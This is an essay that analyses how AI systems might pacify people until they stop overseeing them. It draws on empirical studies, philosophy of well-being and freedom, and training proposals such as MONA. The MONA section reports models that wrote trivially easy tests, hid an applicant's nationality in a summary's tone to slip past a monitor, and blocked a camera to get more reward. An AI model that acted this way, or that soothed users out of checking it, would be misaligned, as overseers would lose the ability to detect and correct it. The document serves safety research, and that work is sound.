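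AI that does this work better and more cheaply would remove the need for people and weaken their deliberate influence. A strike achieves little if machines can replace the strikers. Workers who lose their wages have less to spend, so firms have less reason to respond to what they want. Kulveit and colleagues compare governments in this situation to *rentier states*, which are funded by income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

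Fixing one part of this problem can make another part worse. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income, which would protect people from poverty. But citizens would then depend on the government for their living, and it would no longer need them for revenue.

People might not notice that they are losing control if they are prospering. In a mild version, people are richer than ever but make a shrinking share of important decisions. In a severe version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some necessities become unaffordable. Virtual entertainment and drugs that produce pleasant states of mind might still be plentiful, so even people who were losing the means to live could find cheap ways to feel content.

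Deliberate pacification removes people's willingness to intervene while the controls still work, whereas in gradual disempowerment people may object throughout but have less and less to bargain with. For example, a company that insists on strict human oversight loses business to competitors that don't, however worried its directors are. Contentment makes this worse by delaying objections until people have little power left.

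Kulveit and colleagues' argument is qualitative, and its weakest point is the inference that people who are no longer needed economically would lose political power. Pensioners in many democracies receive more from the state than they pay in, yet politicians court them because they vote, so a group can keep its influence without doing paid work. The example is less reassuring for a whole population that stops working, because pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old and who still staff the government and the army.

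Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI system can reduce individuals' power to set and pursue their own goals, even if it does what they intend at the time and never seeks power for itself. Those intentions may not be in people's true interests.

The loss can happen because a system's advice shapes what people intend next. An assistant might leave out options that its user seems unlikely to choose. The user chooses from what remains, which makes the assistant more confident about what to leave out next time. The user may welcome each recommendation, but the range of choices keeps narrowing.

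Mitelut and colleagues simulated this with assistants that were truthful, did not coerce anyone and followed their users' intentions. Small random biases could still grow through repeated interaction. Assistants that could affect people's values changed them drastically, even when their influence was 10 to 100 times weaker than other influences. The simulations used simple environments, so they show that such a loss is possible but not how quickly it would happen to real people.

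Users might not notice losing control, because people can feel in control when they are not. Mitelut and colleagues therefore want AI systems to preserve human agency as a separate goal, and they expect that AI systems will increasingly judge whether they are preserving it. Human oversight would then depend on trusting an AI system's judgement about whether people could still control AI systems.

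### Western television in East Germany

Nobody can yet observe a society run by AI, so the best evidence on whether contentment makes people stop wanting control comes from people living under governments they couldn't vote out. *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) examines how West German television affected support for East Germany's communist government. Many scholars assumed that the broadcasts had weakened the regime by showing people a freer and richer country.

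Hills and distance kept West German signals out of most of the Dresden district, in the south-east. In a survey of 3,564 people, 64 per cent of those there never watched West German television, compared with 2 per cent in seven other districts. The respondents were mostly teenagers and young adults, with an average age of 23. A state research institute surveyed them between November 1988 and February 1989, and they put their unmarked answers in a sealed urn.

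Viewers and non-viewers expressed about the same support for the regime, but this comparison could mislead because people who disliked the regime may have been more eager to watch. Kern and Hainmueller therefore used the difference in reception between districts, which had little to do with people's opinions. Dresden resembled the other districts in living conditions and in how people had voted in 1946, before television arrived.

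Measured this way, watching West German television *increased* support for the regime by about 0.2 to 0.25 points on a four-point scale, which Kern and Hainmueller put at 11 to 15 per cent. It also raised satisfaction with leisure options by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Kern and Hainmueller conclude that people watched mainly for entertainment, and that a few hours of escape each evening made life under the regime more bearable.

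People's behaviour was consistent with the survey results. Within the Dresden district, counties without reception had about 6 applications to leave the country per 1,000 residents, compared with fewer than 3 in counties with full or partial reception. In the town of Weissenberg, where residents had put up an illegal satellite dish, local officials reported that people were "much more content" and had withdrawn all their applications to leave.

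When the authorities ordered the removal of a satellite dish that served 4,000 households in Marienberg, people held massive protests. Like the campaigners for GPT-4o, the protesters were willing to confront those in charge to keep something they enjoyed. In August 1988, the East German leadership legalised almost all private use of satellite dishes.

This is the best evidence here that entertainment can make people more accepting of rulers they don't control, but the effect was modest and did not save the regime. About two-thirds of the respondents largely or fully agreed that the state used its power in ways that matched their views, yet the Berlin Wall fell less than a year later. Their answers gave little warning of this, perhaps because some hid their real opinions despite the sealed urn and others changed their minds quickly.

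Television does not seem to have brought the regime down either. The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011) reports that Kern's answer was no. In *How did West German TV affect East German protests*, Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern also found no evidence that West German television played an important role in mobilising protesters.

### Unused internet access in Beijing

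People may also not use a source of independent information because they don't expect it to be worth the trouble. Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, recruited 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing and excluded 331 who already had tools to get around internet censorship. They gave a random two-thirds of the rest free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months, through a tool that took less than a minute to set up and normally cost $25 a month.

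Among students who received only the tool, 53 per cent activated it after repeated reminders, while 86 per cent of students who won a free subscription to a video service activated it within a week. Fewer than 5 per cent of those who actively used the tool regularly read foreign news.

Other students received the same tool and four months of encouragement. For the first two months, they received newsletters about blocked websites, but the newsletters had little effect on what they read. For the next two months, they could earn $2.50 for answering each of four quizzes, and they had to visit the Chinese edition of the *New York Times* to find the answers. They began spending 5.6 minutes a week on the site. Over the remaining 14 months, after the payments ended, they spent 4.4 minutes a week longer there than students who had received only the tool.

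Reading the news also made the newly exposed students less trusting of the government and more likely to want changes in Chinese institutions. Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?* puts the fall in their trust at 21 per cent. About 23 per cent of them paid to keep the tool when free access ended.

The students had therefore not lost the ability to care. Chen and Yang think the students had underestimated the value of uncensored news, and that fear of punishment was probably not the main reason they ignored it. Yang, who grew up in China, said in the American Economic Association's *Breaching the Great Firewall* (2019) that a generation raised with a censored internet may have little demand for foreign information.

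People who have never had to inspect an AI system might underrate inspection in the same way. If so, a modest prompt might interest them in it, much as the quizzes did for the students. But the prompt in Beijing came from researchers outside the censorship system, and it led students to read a newspaper the government did not control. If the AI system that needed checking also supplied people's news, there might be no such prompt and no independent source to consult.

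The students were not representative of China or even of their own universities, and reading the news is different from supervising a government. The experiment also did not make anyone content. It shows that people can leave a useful freedom unused without being wireheaded, so disuse alone is not evidence of wireheading.

### Security and the demand for a voice

The strongest evidence against the last link comes from countries that became rich and safe. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy*, Inglehart and Welzel used surveys taken between 1981 and 2001 in 81 societies, which held 85 per cent of the world's population. They found that as people became more secure, they put more emphasis on *self-expression values*, such as personal freedom and choice. These values led them to demand civil liberties and accountable government.

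People in rich societies also became more likely to sign petitions and to join demonstrations and boycotts. This is the opposite of what Tocqueville feared. The process can reverse, but Inglehart and Welzel attribute this to threats to people's survival, which make them care less about self-expression and more willing to accept authoritarian rule.

Young people in rich societies held these values more strongly than their elders, and each generation kept its values as it aged. Poor countries without sustained growth had no such generation gap. This suggests that the conditions people grow up in have a lasting effect on what they want from politics.

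Surveys of this kind can't prove that security causes people to demand a voice. Inglehart and Welzel argue that values mainly shape institutions rather than the reverse, but acknowledge that this claim has been highly controversial. Their data also end long before chatbots appeared.

The demand for oversight may depend on what kind of comfort people have. In the societies Welzel and Inglehart studied, people gained security together with education, income and skills, which made them more independent. *The Role of Ordinary People in Democratization*, their paper, says that democracy emerges when ordinary people have both the values and the resources to put effective pressure on elites. An AI system could give people security without the independence. Someone with a basic income and a devoted chatbot, without anything to offer that others need, would be safe but have little leverage.

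Television distracted the East German viewers from shortages and boredom without making them more secure, and it made them slightly more accepting of the regime. Human wireheading would resemble this distraction more than growing up secure and educated. The evidence therefore gives good reason to doubt that prosperity alone would pacify people, but less reason to think that they would resist a system that acted directly on their feelings.

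### Public and political will in late 2026

People still demand control over AI. On 12 November 2026, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models. According to *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*, an article in Claims Journal, the suit relies on California's laws against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' leaders.

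Tocqueville valued courts because they must hear even the humblest person who complains. A few willing people can start a lawsuit, so it can succeed even if most voters have lost interest. For the same reason, a lawsuit is weak evidence of how most voters feel. To succeed, it still needs a judge who takes it seriously and officials who will enforce the ruling.

The US government has taken a milder approach. On 29 September, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Auditors would add people whose job is to look for problems. But voluntary commitments depend on the continued willingness of company boards and the White House, which the scenario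 supposes could fade.

Polls on AI regulation are a poor guide to whether people would act. At the start of Chen and Yang's experiment, about 69 per cent of students did not say they completely trusted China's central government. A separate test that concealed individual answers gave almost the same figure, so the students were probably answering honestly. Yet hardly any of them read foreign news when they first had the chance. Voters could likewise tell pollsters for years that they wanted AI regulated without changing a vote because of it.

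### What would make a lapse permanent

Oversight could lapse for a while and then recover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way of getting it back. People could be permanently disempowered even if they survived and prospered. Handing decisions to machines doesn't meet this definition as long as people can still replace the machines or revise the arrangement.

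People differ, so the demand for oversight is unlikely to disappear completely. If an AI system pacified 99.9 per cent of a country of 60 million, 60,000 people would still object. Their influence would depend on whether they could win others back faster than they lost supporters. If their number grew by half each year, it would reach 6 million, a tenth of the country, in under 12 years, but if it fell by a tenth each year, it would halve in under seven.

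Chen and Yang's results suggest that interest may spread slowly. When a student who read foreign news learned about a sensitive event, a roommate became 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. A reader with three roommates would therefore inform about 0.4 extra students on average. The researchers could not measure how far news spread beyond the dormitory room, so the true figure may be higher. In their model, giving more students access would not inform the whole student population, but giving all of them access and encouragement would.

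Dissenters also need a way to be heard. Tocqueville thought a free press and independent associations could protect people who were weak on their own. These protections would be much less useful if a few AI systems chose what most people read, or if dissenters lost their jobs to people who used AI, as they do in *AI 2027*.

Rivalry between countries is another obstacle to a complete lapse in oversight, because people in one country might stay alert to an AI system that had pacified people in another. But they might exploit their neighbours' weakness instead of helping them. Competition also gives each side a reason to relax its own oversight, because human checks slow down decisions.

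Rivalry could also end with a winner. In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) describe some experts' view that the first country or company with sufficiently advanced AI could use it to speed up its own research until nobody could catch up, and then force everyone else to stop developing AI. Many other experts reject this forecast. Amadori and colleagues add that a state that won such a race might not remain stable internally.

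Even without rivals, a system would have to keep each new generation content, because altering adults' brains would not alter their children. If Inglehart and Welzel are right that people's early experiences shape their values for life, a generation raised in comfortable dependence might stay content with it, but the system would have to raise the next one in the same conditions. Meanwhile, people might lose the skills they would need to take back control. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon make unnecessary.

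However, even a short lapse can do permanent damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society that has lost interest in oversight has a 5 per cent chance of regaining it each year. The chance that the lapse lasts 50 years is only about 8 per cent. But the chance that it lasts three years is about 86 per cent, and that could be all the time an AI system needs to make its controls useless. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, people have only a few months in which they could probably still shut the system down. East Germans could bring down a regime that many of them had recently said they supported because it still depended on people to defend it.

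## Whether contented people who no longer want control have lost anything

Suppose people stop wanting to control an AI system, and it keeps treating them well for the rest of their lives. Whether they have lost anything depends on what makes a life good for the person living it, and on whether freedom matters apart from that. Surveys can show what people think about these questions but can't settle them.

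### The case that nothing is missing

*Hedonism* about well-being is the view that only pleasure and pain are good or bad for a person in themselves. On this view, love, knowledge and political power matter only through their effect on how life feels. Control over AI is then only a precaution against life getting worse, and people whose lives were certain to stay excellent would lose nothing by giving it up.

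A hedonist can ask critics to say when the loss occurs, since contented people never miss the control they gave up and no hour of their lives is worse without it. Critics who say there is a loss must hold that something can be bad for people without ever affecting how they feel, and many people find that strange.

Hedonists can also explain why people disapprove of wireheading. People who spend the day pursuing pleasure leave their work to others, so much of the disapproval may be about the burden on everyone else. If machines produced everything people needed, that objection would no longer apply. But the Alignment Forum describes this case, a civilisation of wireheads whom robots feed and maintain, and still counts the absence of art, love and scientific discovery as a loss. Overseeing the machines is also work, and if machines do that too, people have to assume that the machines will never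 need correcting.

That assumption matters even to a hedonist. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a year of life is worth 10 units of happiness under a system nobody checks, and 8 under a system people check, because checking is tedious. If the unchecked system has a 1 per cent chance each year of turning against people for good, they can expect about 100 good years, worth 1,000 units. If checking cuts the risk to 0.1 per cent, they can expect about 1,000 good years, worth 8,000. A hedonist should therefore want people to keep control while the risk is real. The dispute between hedonism and other theories is about whether people would lose anything by giving up control to a system that would never fail.

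### Engineered happiness

The philosopher David Pearce wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering. His HedWeb essay *Wirehead Hedonism versus paradise engineering* proposes raising people's *hedonic set-point*, the level of mood they tend to return to after good and bad events. Life would still have better and worse moments, but even the worse ones would feel good.

Pearce rejects the lever-pressing rat as a picture of this future. He also rejects soma, the drug in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, because it sustains a static and loveless society. He calls drugs and electrodes "dirty and inelegant stopgaps" and prefers genetic changes. He expects happier people to be more curious and more varied, partly because drugs that act on dopamine tend to increase exploration and willpower.

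Pearce's proposal to raise people's happiness set-point is a defence of happiness, not of human wireheading. *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (Pearce, 2019) considers why almost nobody likes the idea of turning themselves into "utilitronium", matter that does nothing but feel intense bliss. One reason is that the result intuitively wouldn't be them, but a higher set-point seems to preserve most of a person's values, memories and preferences. Those preferences could include wanting to oversee AI, so someone could be as happy as Pearce hopes without losing that wish.

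In an interview on HedWeb, Pearce describes himself as a negative utilitarian, someone who gives priority to ending suffering. He points out that this view, unlike classical utilitarianism, doesn't oblige a superintelligence to replace a blissful civilisation with utilitronium.

The revised edition of *Wirehead Hedonism versus Paradise Engineering* (Pearce, 2026) answers the objection that raising people's mood is a form of reward hacking. Pearce argues that a person has no outside designer, so there is no gap between what a designer wanted and what the reward measures. This argument works for people who choose to alter their own mood, but it fails if an AI system alters them to earn their approval, because an outside party is then using their satisfaction as a measure of success. Pearce also accepts that giving people more pleasure while removing their motivation to engage with the world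 would be wireheading in the bad sense.

*Losing the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, takes the opposite view of pleasure by itself. It describes galaxies full of copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure, all feeling as much of it as possible forever, and calls this a tragedy compared with a future of people who care about one another and live full lives. A hedonist would disagree. Philosophers who want to change the hedonist's mind usually turn to Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment, the experience machine.

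### The experience machine

Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could stimulate your brain to make you feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank. If only experience matters, you should plug in for life. Nozick expected most people to refuse, because they want to do these things and not just feel as if they were. In his 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes, everyone else can use a machine too, so nobody has to stay out to help others.

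When the philosopher Dan Weijers put Nozick's original experience machine case to 79 people, only 16 per cent said they would plug in. But about a third of those who refused ignored the rules of the scenario, for example by worrying that the machine might break down.

Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they were already in a machine and could leave. When the life outside was in a maximum-security prison, 87 per cent preferred to stay, as did 50 per cent when it was the life of a millionaire in Monaco. If people simply valued reality, most should have chosen to leave. De Brigard attributed the results to *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for things as they are.

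Weijers tried to remove that bias by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has already spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his best experiences happened in the machine. About 55 per cent of 82 people said Boris should choose the machine for the rest of his life.

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objected that Boris would have far more pleasure in the machine, so people could value reality and still think the extra pleasure outweighed it. In Rowland's version of the story, both of Boris's possible lives were equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality.

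*There's No Place Like Home* (Weijers, 2019) reports two further surveys in which people chose for themselves. In the second survey's scenario, their family and friends had all decided to enter machines of their own.

| Question | People asked | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nozick's original case | 79 | 16% |
| Already in a machine, prison outside | About 24 | 87% |
| Already in a machine, wealth in Monaco outside | About 24 | 50% |
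| Boris, much happier in the machine | 82 | 55% |
| Boris, equally happy either way | 81 | 10% |
| Yourself, in a revised version of Nozick's case | 140 | 42% |
| The same, with family and friends in machines | 101 | 68% |

Status quo bias explains only part of this. Weijers split the rise from 16 to 55 per cent into steps. Removing distractions from the story added about 16 percentage points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and giving the stranger a life already divided between machine and reality added another 12. The philosopher Basil Smith offered another explanation, that people sensibly want to keep particular relationships and places. The jump from 42 to 68 per cent fits this, since reality appealed to people much less once others had left it.

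Rowland's result is the most direct evidence that people value reality for its own sake, but the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the study badly flawed because participants had no option to say that the two lives were equally good. Rowland had a partial reply. Participants explained their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said that it made no difference. Indifferent people would also have split about evenly between the two answers. De Brigard (2025) still argues in *Reality Doesn't Matter* that bias plays a role, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

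However, human wireheading need not cut anyone off from reality. People could see the world accurately and simply be pleased with it. A study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested something closer to this by replacing the machine with a pill that makes people feel good regardless of events but doesn't change what they perceive. The share of participants who accepted rose from 29 to 53 per cent. Agreeing to take such a pill is still different from agreeing to let an AI system administer it, or to lose the wish to stop as well.

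De Brigard's result is another reason not to rely on what pacified people say, since many people want to stay in whatever life they already have.

### Wanting only what one can have

Some philosophers think that people's lives go well when they get what they want. On the simplest version of this theory, people who no longer want control lose nothing by not having it. The theory of *adaptive preferences* gives a reason to doubt that conclusion.

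Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If the fox has lost nothing because it no longer wants the grapes, a government could satisfy its citizens by putting good things out of reach until they stopped wanting them. Elster therefore looks at how a preference arose. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because it couldn't reach them, and it didn't notice the change. Elster doesn't object in the same way when people deliberately train themselves to want less, or when they try both town and country life and come to prefer one.

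One test for an adaptive preference is to put the grapes within the fox's reach and see whether it eats them. This test would miss human wireheading, because the off switch was within reach all along and altered people would still ignore it. Strictly speaking, their preference isn't adaptive, because an AI system changed them while they still had control, rather than their adjusting after they lost it. Elster treats manipulation by others as a separate way of shaping preferences. Adaptive preference describes drift better, since in drift people may first lose influence and then stop minding.

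Donald Bruckner defends many adaptive preferences in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009). People constantly adjust their preferences to what is possible, and an injured athlete who comes to love coaching hasn't made a mistake. Bruckner thinks such preferences can be worth following if the person endorses them. That condition works well in the athlete's case, but it gives little protection against a system that could also change what people endorse.

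Martha Nussbaum judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, rather than by how satisfied they are. Her list of these central *capabilities* includes reflecting critically on one's own life and taking part in political choices. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), she describes badly malnourished women in rural India who apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government programme taught them about it, so their earlier lack of complaint was poor evidence that they were well off.

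Nussbaum doesn't require anyone to use these capabilities, so on her account someone who could vote but prefers gardening has lost nothing. But she counts a person's inner powers as part of a capability, along with outside conditions. If the system has damaged pacified people's power to think critically about whether to use the switch, they have lost something even though they could still press it.

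Critics worry that this approach lets outsiders overrule people who know their own situation better. The philosopher Uma Narayan describes women in a religious community in Delhi who veil and live in seclusion, resenting some of the restrictions but valuing other parts of this life. In Narayan's view, they are bargaining within their constraints and have not been duped. Someone who trusts an AI system may likewise have weighed the alternatives, so their lack of interest in oversight is not enough to show that their judgement has been damaged.

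### The contented slave

Defenders of American slavery argued that enslaved people were happy, and that food and shelter made up for their lack of freedom. *When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) quotes two of these defenders, George Fitzhugh and James Henry Hammond. Visitors from the North who heard enslaved people singing in the fields also took their singing as a sign of happiness. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, answered that "slaves sing most when they are most unhappy".

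Douglass's answer refutes the factual claim. It also shows how easily people with power misread those without it, especially when it suits them. Krook goes further and argues that people deprived of freedom can never be truly happy. If that were so, human wireheading would be impossible by definition, and a hedonist could agree that slavery was wrong simply because it caused misery. The harder case is a slave who really is content. Most people think such a person is still wronged, so the reason can't be unhappiness alone.

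The republican theory of freedom, which Philip Pettit has done most to develop, gives another reason. In *The Instability of Freedom as Noninterference* (2011), Pettit starts from an argument by Isaiah Berlin. If freedom meant only that nobody stopped you from doing what you wanted, a prisoner could become free by learning to want to stay in the cell. Since this is absurd, Berlin concluded that freedom requires a person's other options to be open too, including those the person doesn't want.

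Pettit then supposes that all the doors are open, but a doorkeeper can close any of them at will. If open doors were enough for freedom, a prisoner could become free by flattering the doorkeeper into leaving them open. Pettit finds this as absurd as the first case, because the prisoner still depends on the doorkeeper's goodwill. Freedom therefore requires that nobody has such uncontrolled power. His best-known example is Nora in Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband lets her do almost anything she likes. She isn't free, because he could withdraw his permission at any time.

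Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's definition of domination to superintelligent AI. One party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices on an arbitrary basis, meaning that nothing forces the more powerful party to respect the other's interests as the other judges them. On this definition, a kind superintelligence would still dominate people if they couldn't effectively challenge its decisions, even if it promised never to harm them. Sparrow compares people in that position to pets with kind owners.

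This argument still applies to people with a working off switch if the system can remove their wish to use it. The switch then limits the system's power only as long as the system leaves that wish alone. On Pettit's theory, people have therefore lost something as soon as the system has the power to pacify them and nobody can stop it, even before it pacifies anyone.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) doubts that such domination must be bad. By Sparrow's reasoning, people should also hope there is no God, since an all-powerful being could interfere with them even if it were good. Luck imagines a decadent humanity about to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. A friendly AI that can stop the attack against people's wishes seems better than one that can't. Parents also hold power over their children that the children can't control. Luck concludes that people should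 want as much freedom as is compatible with being stopped for the right reasons.

The alien example is persuasive because the AI prevents a terrible wrong to others. Pacifying people who want to inspect the AI has no such justification, and it removes a way to find out whether the AI has the right motives. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold this power, and acknowledges that adults aren't vulnerable as children are.

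### Trust and acquiescence

People may leave an AI system alone because they trust it or because it has changed them. Trust respects people's freedom only if they have accurate information about the system, including its failures, and can withdraw their trust and act on that decision. People who acquiesce because the system has changed them can look the same from outside, but they would continue to acquiesce even if they learned that the system was failing.

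Deception violates the first condition, and changing what people care about, as with the converted Bob, undermines the second. Someone who knowingly chooses permanent wireheading meets the first condition when choosing but gives up the second. People have long disagreed about whether anyone may give up their future freedom in this way, but choosing to do so is still very different from being altered without consent.

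It helps to ask whether the same method would have won people over to a dangerous system just as well. People who read an honest inspection report are reassured if the system is safe and alarmed if it is unsafe, but flattery or a pleasant drug can reassure them in either case.

A person's approval is evidence that a system is safe only if they are more likely to approve of safe systems than unsafe ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and that after honest inspections a person approves of 90 per cent of safe systems and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. Their approval then raises the chance that the system is safe from 50 to about 82 per cent. If soothing makes them approve of 95 per cent of both kinds, their approval leaves the chance at 50 per cent. Pacified people and anyone who relies on their judgement have therefore lost a way of learning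 about the system.

### An assistant that nobody checks

Imagine a city's water engineers use a truthful AI assistant to decide which pipes to repair. It makes 10,000 decisions a year, and one in 1,000 is wrong. At first the engineers check every decision and find about ten mistakes a year. Checking is dull, and the assistant is better at choosing repairs than they are, so they gradually cut back to checking ten random decisions a year. Nobody has deceived or soothed them, and they can still switch the assistant off.

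The engineers' trust was first based on excellent information, but that information is going out of date. If the assistant became ten times worse, with one decision in 100 wrong, ten random checks would have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding a mistake in a given year. Unless burst pipes revealed the problem first, the engineers would need about seven years to have an even chance of noticing. The assistant may not detect that it has become worse, so it can remain truthful throughout.

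What the theories conclude depends mainly on why the engineers no longer check:

| Theory | They can check but seldom bother | They have forgotten how to check | The assistant soothed them out of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | No loss while life stays good | No loss in itself, but more risk | No loss in itself, but more risk |
| Elster | They learned this preference from experience | Adaptive, if they stopped wanting to check because they couldn't | Manipulation, so their contentment proves little |
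| Nussbaum | They have a capability and choose not to use it | They have lost the capability | They have lost part of it if their judgement is damaged |
| Pettit | Free, if they could really replace the assistant | Dominated, if nobody else can challenge it | Dominated, because the assistant controls the check on itself |

Krook would worry even about the engineers who can still check, since people who hand over decisions may lose the skill to make them. Krook compares handing over decisions to a conservatorship, in which a court appoints a guardian for someone who can't manage their own affairs. The guardian may make better decisions, in which case people who insist on deciding for themselves get worse results. Krook holds that no reward can make up for a loss of autonomy. That claim seems too strong for decisions about water pipes, since people already leave many technical decisions to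 experts and remain free in the rest of their lives. The claim is more plausible if one system makes most of the important decisions and no other expert could replace it.

The engineers could lose their ability to check even if their will did not weaken as Tocqueville feared. They may still say they could take over whenever they liked, long after everyone who knew how has retired.

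## Training methods and rules meant to prevent it

Engineers will find it hard to keep checking an assistant if its training rewards it for persuading them to stop. Several proposals would change the training so that a system gets less reward, or none, from changing people. Companies and governments also have rules about manipulation, but most of these cover cruder kinds of influence than gradually making people content to give up control.

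### Judging the future by today's standards

A system has less reason to change its owner's standards if its plans won be scored by the new ones. Everitt and colleagues examine an agent that scores every future state by its present reward function. They trace the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for programs that can rewrite their own code. A household assistant that worked this way would plan next month's cleaning by the standards its owner holds today. If the owner came to accept a dirty kitchen, the plan's score would not rise, so the assistant would have no reason to lower the owner's standards to get better ratings.

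When the reward function changes, an agent with this design starts planning by the new one, whereas the initial-reward objective locks in the first. The agent may therefore undo its earlier work. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, it might push rocks into the goal area and later clear them out to make room for diamonds.

How the agent responds to such a change depends on how it plans. The agent that avoided the user in the grid foresaw the change and had a reason to prevent it. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that plans as though its present rule will govern all its later actions. This agent does not avoid the user or change the values itself, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds as intended. However, it also does nothing to protect its reward function from accidents.

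The result depends on an assumption that suits software better than people. Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward function is "private", meaning that it affects the world only through what the agent does. A few lines of code in a robot may well be private in this sense, but an owner's standards also affect what the owner does. If the assistant persuades its owner to stop cooking, the kitchen will be cleaner, even by the owner's earlier standards. If the owner loses interest in the off switch, they will leave the assistant running, and it can clean for longer. The assistant no longer gains by making its owner easier to please, but it may still gain by changing them so that they interfere less with its cleaning.

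Another design scores the future by the reward function that would have developed if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. An assistant built this way could allow for changes in its owner's tastes but would gain nothing by steering them. It would still have a reason to find out what those tastes would have been under the harmless policy, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might do so by objectionable means, such as interrogating the owner. It might also ignore real corrections. If the owner became stricter after catching the assistant in a mistake, the assistant could disregard the new strictness because the harmless policy would not have provoked it.

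### Giving no credit for changing the person

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call a part of the world *delicate* if it is both hard to write a reward for and easy to harm on purpose. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs. Designers may be unable to rank such beliefs from better to worse, and it might be unethical to try. Farquhar and colleagues therefore propose removing a system's incentive to affect beliefs at all, instead of rewarding it for giving people the right ones.

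The method uses causal influence diagrams, which trace how an action can lead to reward. Designers choose a default action, such as doing nothing or following a policy they trust. They calculate how much reward another action would earn if the delicate part developed as it would have under the default, while everything else responded to the other action. For the household assistant, this counts reward earned through changes to the kitchen but not through changes to the owner's mind. Judging the future by today's reward function is a special case in which the delicate part stays as it is now.

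In a small example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. If designers treat the person's position as delicate, the agent calculates the value of pushing as though the person would still be there afterwards. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path.

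If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the same agent takes the short path. Farquhar and colleagues present this as an advantage, because the agent adapts to events it did not intend. It is less reassuring if the delicate part is a person's wish to oversee AI. A system trained this way would have no incentive to remove the wish, but if something else removed it, the system could take full advantage and would have no incentive to bring it back.

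The calculation requires knowledge that designers rarely have. They need to draw the right diagram, at least partly observe states such as beliefs, and estimate what would have happened under the default. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments alone can't reveal these effects over more than one step, so designers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions. Someone must also decide which parts of a person are delicate. If the list includes political opinions but leaves out fondness for the assistant, training can still reward the assistant for making people fond of it.

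### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted judge

Training an AI only on immediate results removes the reward for gradually making people less resistant, but it also favours clickbait. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) designed MONA ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval") to avoid both problems in future systems whose plans people can't fully understand.

Ordinary training strengthens an action according to the reward it brings now plus all the reward that follows. MONA strengthens it according to

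immediate reward + approval

where approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to. The system can therefore learn long plans, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. If a strange first step pays off only because it sets up a trick for later, the system gets no credit for the payoff.

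The researchers compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings. In one, a language model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, so its score rose while its code remained poor. With MONA, it scored lower, but its code did better on tests it had not written.

In another setting, a model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalized any mention of it. The model with ordinary training learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but described the same finances doubtfully when the researchers changed only the word "Welsh" to "English".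 The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this.

The last setting was a grid in which an agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the episode after one box went in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. Blocking the camera is a very simple form of reward tampering, but none of the three settings included a person whose preferences could change.

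Farquhar and colleagues prove that when a MONA agent chooses an action, it has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. It can therefore still gain by making the overseer think an action is better than it is. The researchers say MONA can't prevent sycophancy, because a single flattering reply earns its reward at once.

MONA may not prevent gradual pacification. It blocks plans whose steps earn a high reward only in combination, such as annoying people for a month to make them grateful later. But if each reassuring reply gets a slightly better rating than an honest one, MONA's short-sighted training will favour reassurance every time, and a thousand such replies may change the user as much as a deliberate plan would.

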